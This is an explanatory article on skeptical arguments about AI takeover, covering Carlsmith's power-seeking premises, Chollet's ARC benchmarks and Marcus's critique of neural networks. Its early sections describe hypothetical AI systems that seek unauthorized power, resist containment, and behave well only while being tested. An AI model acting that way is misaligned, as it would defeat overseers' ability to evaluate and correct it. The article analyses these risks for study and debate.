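# Skeptical arguments that AGI is far off or would not seek power successfully

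## The argument for AI takeover and where skeptics reject it

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over the world's resources and institutions and people cannot win it back. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) recall in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all pointed to long-term risks from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this old idea to a wide public in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Several prominent researchers deny that a takeover could happen soon, or at all. The best known are François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, and Oren Etzioni, the first head of the Allen Institute for AI. Their objections differ and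 sometimes contradict one another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people in practically every field. Much of the present dispute is about whether large language models (LLMs) can lead to either. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. It becomes an agent when it takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or using websites.

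An AI system has misaligned goals when its goals differ from what its developers or users intended. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the people in charge have authorized. Neither term implies malice, as Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stressed in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). The concern, he wrote, is that a system would use all available resources to pursue its goal, whatever that goal was, and cause human extinction as a side effect.

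### Carlsmith's six premises

An agent with almost any goal will do better with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable planner has a reason to seek them. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) calls the resulting argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and treats it as one of two influential cases for catastrophic risk from AI. The version easiest to test is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and now works at the AI developer Anthropic, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

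Carlsmith argues that this danger differs from other accidents because a power-seeking agent would actively oppose efforts to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking agent would also try to spread and resist the people cleaning it up. He is more cautious about a popular analogy, which says that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train AI systems.

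The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining more computing power or stopping people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans in this sense but does not qualify, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in deployment. A system would need that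 knowledge to behave well only while people were testing it.

An APS system need not be an AGI. A system could meet the definition by being superhuman at hacking and research but poor at much else, so even if skeptics are right that AGI is far off, that does not rule out APS systems.

Carlsmith's premises, with the probability he gave each in 2021, are these:

1. Feasibility, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith based the figure on his own forecast and on studies at Open Philanthropy, and thought anything below about 10% "weirdly confident".
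2. Incentives, 80%. People have strong incentives to build such systems, since planning and awareness of the wider world help with many valuable tasks. His main doubt was that collections of specialized systems, without broad goals, might do the same work.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek unauthorized power in the situations they actually meet than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. Carlsmith thought training against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release.
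4. Harmful power-seeking, 65%. Some deployed systems do seek power because of faults in their objectives, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller incidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react.
5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith did not regard this as a foregone conclusion. Governments could pass laws or ban some systems, much as nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back nuclear power.
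6. Catastrophe, 95%. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

### Multiplying the premises

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them. The running product is 52% after feasibility (65%) and incentives (80%), 20.8% after alignment difficulty (40%), 13.5% after harmful power-seeking (65%), 5.4% after disempowerment (40%), and 5.1% after catastrophe (95%). He reported it as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

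He cautioned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he entered low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also described the overall probability as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false.

A skeptic who rejects a single premise can lower the total substantially. If someone accepts every figure except the one for alignment difficulty, and puts that at 10% instead of 40%, the product becomes 65% × 80% × 10% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 1.3%, a quarter of the original. Changing only the disempowerment figure, from 40% to 5%, gives a total of about 0.6%. If any premise is certainly false, the product is zero.

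Doubt about feasibility has a different effect because that premise includes a date. A skeptic who gives APS systems a 10% chance by 2070 lowers the total to 0.8%. But the other five figures still multiply to 7.9%, and if they also held for a later arrival, that risk would come later. They might not hold, because researchers would have had more time to work on alignment. Even Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks Carlsmith's total is far too low, would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070, according to a summary of his replies in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

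The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In the final round, in May 2023, the group gave higher figures than his for feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%). The product of those three is about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 20.8%. Their figures for the remaining premises were lower than his, at 25% for harmful power-seeking, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about 0.2%.

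The same group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 40%, half its figure for APS systems. Carlsmith accepts that the two estimates are compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. He moved his own overall estimate only somewhat towards the group's lower one, because he did not find its written arguments very persuasive and because he regards the catastrophe premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority.

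### Whether many stages bias the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argues that this way of estimating tends to produce numbers that are too low. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is the statistician Nate Silver's stage-by-stage forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the presidential nomination. People tend to give each stage a middling probability because a high one sounds overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that a forecaster who does this can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero by adding stages. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that estimates also come out too low because people adjust the probabilities of later stages too little when they imagine that the early ones have already come true, and because they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

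Multiplying the probabilities of the stages correctly gives the probability that all of them happen, provided that each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened. The bias comes from the probabilities people supply, or from treating a stage as necessary when it is not.

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each of *n* stages near 50%, which drives the total towards 1 in 2^*n*, or about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the multi-stage structure was largely responsible for it. His own figures for a three-stage version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. When he then worked through the six premises, he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he too had fallen for the bias. That drop is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%, most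 of which must come from disagreement about AI and about how competently people would respond, as Soares himself said of the three-stage comparison.

In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises, which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the figures to be consistent with the longer version. He made a stronger point in his replies to Soares, that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, should be tiny. He thinks a takeover by 2070 requires at least three separate things: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

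Soares answered that one can also break survival into stages. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, though critics make the same objection to his own premises.

The superforecasters' answers show a gap of the kind Yudkowsky describes. Their overall estimate for all six premises was 1%, five times the product of their median answers for the individual premises, as Carlsmith noted. Part of the gap may be a statistical artefact, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a skeptic who lowers the probability of every premise a little and then presents a very small total, and much weaker against someone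 with a specific reason to think that one premise is false.

### Which premise each skeptic rejects

Most prominent skeptics have a specific reason for rejecting the argument, but their reasons usually differ. The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges instrumental convergence, the idea behind the whole argument. It concludes that the leading defenses of this idea, including formal theorems about power-seeking, do not establish the strong version that the argument needs.

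| Premise | Who doubts it | Ground for the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Chollet, Marcus, LeCun | LLMs do not lead to AGI |
| Feasibility | Etzioni | Superintelligence is a distant prospect |
| Incentives | Etzioni | Intelligence is separate from autonomy, so a capable system need not act on its own |
| Alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking | LeCun | Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate |
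| Harmful power-seeking | *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* | The leading arguments do not show that agents would seek power on the scale required |
| Disempowerment | Most of the superforecasters | Even very damaging power-seeking would probably fall short of full control |

The skeptics' arguments match Carlsmith's premises only roughly. His feasibility premise does not mention LLMs, and a researcher who thinks LLMs are a dead end may still expect another method to succeed before 2070. To reject the premise, the skeptic also needs a reason to think that no other method will succeed by then. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy could equally count against harmful power-seeking, since a system that takes no actions of its own has little means of seizing power.

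People can doubt that AGI is near and still think it is dangerous. Marcus worries about the risks of AI while doubting that LLMs lead to AGI. Some of the people who did most to spread the concern also expected a long wait. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin early because they thought the research would take decades.

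Etzioni and his critics disagreed about this point in 2016. He had surveyed AI researchers about when superintelligence would arrive. He took the answer "more than 25 years" to mean that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and hence that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he hadn't asked respondents about a threat, and that the same reasoning would excuse people from worrying about climate change. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

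## Chollet's case that skill is not intelligence

François Chollet doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. His doubt follows from a definition of intelligence he published three years before ChatGPT appeared, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). He argued that AI researchers were wrong to count a machine's win against people at a particular task, such as a board game or video game, as progress towards general intelligence. In his view, a win shows only skill, while intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills, and a machine can have a great deal of skill with very little of that ability.

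### How developers buy skill

People need planning, memory and several kinds of learning to play chess well, and in the 1970s many researchers expected a champion chess program to need them too. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. What its builders had learned applied only to similar board games.

Chollet says developers can give a program skill at a task they know in advance by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store millions of game positions with a good move for each, and answer a new position with the move for the most similar stored one. With enough examples it would play well at any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but those examples would not help it with a different game. In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning systems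 were conceptually close to such a lookup table. He pointed to OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

An old complaint about such arguments is that critics move the goalposts by deciding, each time a computer learns to do something, that it did not take intelligence. Chollet replies that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to use general abilities to learn the game, but that a machine's skill may instead come from the general abilities of the engineers who built it.

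### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains skill at new tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it learned from practice (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice (the generalization difficulty). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The comparison holds only for a stated range of tasks, and Chollet chooses the tasks that people can learn.

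The formal version uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a piece of data *s*, written *H*(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when given *r* as input. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves a task well enough, *B* the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice cases, and *I* the system before any practice.

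- Priors: *P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *I*)] / *H*(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- Experience: *E* is the sum, over all practice steps, of the amount by which each step's data shortens what is missing from the solution, divided by *H*(*S*). Only information that is relevant and new to the system counts.
- Generalization difficulty: *G* = *H*(*S* | *B*, *I*) / *H*(*S*). This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the best short program for the practice cases.

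The core of the formula is the ratio *G* / (*P* + *E*). Chollet multiplies it by the skill required and the value of the task, weights it by the probability of each course of practice that leads to that skill, and averages over all the tasks. In an invented example, a system with *P* = 0.2 and *E* = 0.3 on a task with *G* = 0.4 has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A system with the same priors that needs *E* = 0.8 to reach the same skill has a ratio of 0.4.

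A task with no generalization difficulty adds nothing to a system's intelligence under Chollet's measure, however well the system does on it. Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The practice cases are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". It gets a test point at −0.1, labeled "true", wrong because it discards information from the practice cases that the test requires. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right.

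Nobody can compute algorithmic complexity exactly, so the formula can guide the design of tests but cannot score a real system. Chollet offered it as a useful definition without claiming it was the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The distinction between skill and efficient learning matters for the argument about takeover because Carlsmith's account of a dangerous system does not specify how the system acquired its skills. If developers used enormous amounts of training data to give a system superhuman skill at hacking, it could meet his capability condition and still do badly on Chollet's formula.

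### A puzzle worked in words

Chollet's paper came with a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three worked examples. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid, both coloured and no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker then sees a new input and has three attempts to draw the whole output grid exactly.

In one puzzle, each input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Suppose it moves three cells to the right in the first example and five cells down in the second. The rule "move red three cells right" fits only the first example. To find a rule that fits both, the test-taker has to treat connected cells of one colour as an object, notice that the blue object does not move, and infer that the red one moves towards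 it until they touch. The test grid has the shapes in different places, so copying an earlier answer does not work.

The puzzles involve no language and require only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate in people. Each puzzle has its own rule, which was meant to limit how much developers could raise a program's skill through built-in knowledge or training data. In 2019 he suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called that claim highly speculative and warned that it might fail if ARC had shortcuts he had not foreseen.

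### How the later versions differ

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now develops the tests and runs yearly competitions on them. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles use the same grid format but require longer chains of reasoning, in which several rules apply in sequence or a shape stands for something else. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper for the third version.

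ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The player has to explore, build a model of the rules, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

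The foundation made 135 games and published 25 of them. It made the private ones harder and different in kind so that practice on the public games would help less. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game. An average player would not finish them all.

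### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each completed level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. The foundation squares the ratio so that an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of half credit. Computation between actions does not lower the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

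The foundation sets the baseline for a level by ranking the people who completed it by their number of actions and taking the one in the middle. With four or five finishers, that is the person with the third-fewest actions. The rule was stricter at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was then the second-best of the ten players and that an AI got no extra credit for beating it. The text of the April revision allows an AI that beats the baseline up to 115% credit for a level, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. The total for a game cannot exceed 100% in either case. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

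To save money, the foundation also stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the run with 100 actions would end at 50 with no credit. A low score is hard to interpret, because an AI that completed every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Other methods did better. The winner of the 2020 competition reached about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition result was 53.5%, from systems that kept training during the test.

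On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through many intermediate steps before they answer. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which his rules had always allowed.

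ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, brought scores back down. LLMs without reasoning scored 0% at its release, according to an announcement by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, reproduced in Willison (2025). That April, o3 on a medium setting scored about 3%, while people averaged 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on 17 November.

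On ARC-AGI-3 the rise took months. These are the main scores on its semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models:

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Same short prompt for every model, no harness |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
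| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The March figure is from the April revision. Under the original rules, the best score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result. The later scores near 100% may therefore also come from that kind of harness and should not be compared with 62.7%.

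### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

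The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8% and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. The 99.9% is arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that most of its remaining failures under the Standard harness came from losing track of its own work. The gap was wider at medium reasoning effort, where Astra scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter.

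The foundation had reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain human insight into particular games, and at first it excluded them from its official scores. The Provider Adapter is different because it manages memory and because Astra's score with it comes from private games. The foundation now publishes both results.

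It also took the Duke result as evidence that models had no trouble perceiving the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the very low scores of early 2026 were weaker evidence that models could not explore or plan.

### Whether the results refute him

In an August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that LLMs could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. The o3 result followed four months later. He has since argued that reasoning models are a different kind of system because they can adapt to a new problem as they work, while a plain LLM retrieves and blends patterns from its training data. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) restated the narrower claim that large-scale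 pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

Chollet's narrower claim, about LLMs without reasoning, has held up. According to the launch paper, the latest of these models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, seven years after he devised it. But a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, and the paper describes these systems as "LLM-based". Anyone who concluded from the 2024 talk that the companies building LLMs were heading for a dead end would have predicted the ARC scores badly. The results count against Chollet if "LLM" includes reasoning models, as it commonly does.

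Chollet and his colleagues have a second defence, based on the 2019 paper, that the scores may reflect extensive training rather than intelligence. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to cells by the colours that ARC assigns to its numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation suspects that models have trained, by design or by accident, on so many similar puzzles that the private ones are no longer new to them. The colours show that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but not how much they contributed to the score.

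ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to rule this out, but it was beaten in about six months. In February 2026, Chollet wrote on X that he expected models to master it in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported, however, that around the test's launch he told Fast Company any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The first statement implies that a fast rise could come from targeted training, while the second treats it as a sign of real progress. Which statement fits Astra depends on what it was trained on, which can't be determined from its score.

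Some evidence suggests real progress. Astra was efficient in the sense that the benchmark measures, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. Other results support Chollet's suspicion of the older tests. In November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so whatever produced its high puzzle scores did not carry over.

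On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, no ARC score could prove that Astra is intelligent. The formula divides by everything relevant that a system knew beforehand, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions within a game. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. If a system with vast knowledge passes, that is therefore only weak evidence against his view, though a failure would be strong evidence for it. This makes his definition hard to refute, but ARC supports him less now that the best models pass all three versions.

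Astra still costs much more than people do. Its runs cost about $340 to $475 per game, depending on the harness, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 for each game they solved.

### His own forecasts

In 2025, after reasoning models had arrived, Chollet shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, which would put it around 2030. He therefore does not reject Carlsmith's feasibility premise, which allows until 2070. He disagrees about how to reach AGI. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build systems that solve new problems by assembling programs from a growing library of reusable parts, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He expects such systems to speed up science, though he has also written against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

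The five-year estimate predates Astra. After Astra's release, Chollet posted its Standard score as 66%, slightly above the 62.7% in the foundation's table. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the foundation called the model "meaningful progress towards generalisation" and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking.

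According to the March 2026 paper that launched ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Chollet designed, reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, but much other work does not. Astra's score does not settle this claim, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 also give exact feedback by ending a level when the player wins.

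## Marcus's case that neural networks fail outside their training data

Gary Marcus shares Chollet's suspicion that skill at familiar tasks can hide a lack of general ability, but his diagnosis is more specific. He argues that neural networks answer new questions by interpolating between their training examples and do not reliably learn abstract rules that hold for every case. In his view, they lack out-of-distribution generalization, the ability to perform well on cases unlike those in the training data. Marcus, now an emeritus professor at New York University, made this argument in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), long before the first LLMs.

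### A network that sees only even numbers

His best-known example uses the identity function, the rule that the output equals the input. Suppose a programmer writes numbers as four binary digits, so that 2 is 0010 and 4 is 0100. The programmer builds a simple network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, trains it on even numbers until it reproduces them, then enters 15, which is 1111. A person who has seen the same examples will answer 1111, but the network typically answers 1110, which is 14.

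Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was 0 throughout training, and the last output unit learned to stay off. The standard training method changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from the last input unit, which was never active, never changed. Learning to copy the other three digits did not help, because each digit had its own connections. The network could still copy an even number it had never seen, since each of the first three digits had been both 0 and 1 in training.

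The examples alone do not show that the person is right, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit every even number equally well. People prefer the first rule because they readily think in terms of variables (for any *x*, return *x*), and Marcus believes that this ability appears very early. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of invented syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants then reacted differently to "wo fe wo", which has the same pattern, and "wo fe fe", which does not, although all the syllables were new to them.

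Engineers can build a network that passes the even-number test by making all the digits share one set of connections. Marcus allowed for this in 2001. He argued that minds need operations on variables, and he accepted that a neural network could carry them out. Modern LLMs share connections across positions in a text and copy unfamiliar strings well, so the original example is not evidence against them. His wider worry still applies, because developers can rarely tell which rule a large network has learned until they meet a case where the possible rules give different answers.

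If Marcus is right, an AI system that tried to take power would be prone to mistakes in situations unlike its training data. But the good behaviour that developers had trained into it could also fail in those situations, so his argument does not show that such a system would be safe.

### Hybrid systems and the limits of scaling

As a remedy, Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older, rule-based programs that manipulate explicit symbols. In his New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.* (2025), he argued that adding data improves language models only to a degree. He wanted AI to work more like the mind as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes it, with slow, deliberate reasoning supplementing fast, automatic judgement.

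Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how a hybrid can work. A symbolic program derives everything it can from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the symbolic program tries again. The language model may make poor suggestions, but the symbolic program accepts only steps that follow from its rules. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

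Most of the industry invested in scaling up neural networks. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described scaling laws, under which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Marcus objected in a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that predicting words well is different from understanding them, and that the laws were only observed trends, which might stop. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, publicly mocked him.

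The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more careful reply in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. Marcus had taken GPT's absurd mistakes as evidence that it had no world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen. Alexander answered that people don't have a tidy world model either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well, and that a network might acquire something similar.

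By 2025 Marcus thought events had proved him right. He declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Grok 3 had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, yet it generated a report for him of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He expected the new reasoning models to help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. That August he found that GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess.

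The title of the 2022 essay looks wrong now, because reasoning models are deep-learning systems and have since passed all three versions of Chollet's test. The narrower claim about pure scaling has held up better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment, which goes beyond scaling up the 2020 methods. But Marcus himself described reasoning time as a new thing to scale, so it is hard to say how much of the scaling hypothesis has failed.

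He also told investors to expect a major correction, possibly soon. Eighteen months later, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

Marcus found support in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. The researchers asked the models to write out every move and checked the list with a simulator.

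On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

The researchers also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, in which a small boat has to carry pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together. The Apple team suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles were rare on the web. This failure fits Marcus's argument better than the collapse does, because the task was shorter but less familiar.

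In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus wrote that Apple's paper had all but destroyed the idea that these models reason reliably. Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that models did well when he asked for a program to print the moves. Lawsen later described his paper as a joke that had got out of hand, and it contained errors, but he was right about River Crossing.

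Output limits explain only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. If a move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Fifteen disks would need more than 300,000. Rare errors also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish seven disks without a mistake 88% of the time, but ten disks only 36% of the time. A steep fall in accuracy shows that the model cannot apply a simple rule as reliably as an ordinary program, but it does not prove that the model has stopped reasoning.

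Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). Their models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they worked through the puzzle in stages. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when those puzzles had solutions. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant reported solving a 20-disk puzzle, which took more than a million moves, without an error. They split the task into single moves, supplied the strategy each time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. An LLM could thus follow the rule reliably within a strict procedure built by engineers, an arrangement close to what Marcus recommends.

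### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

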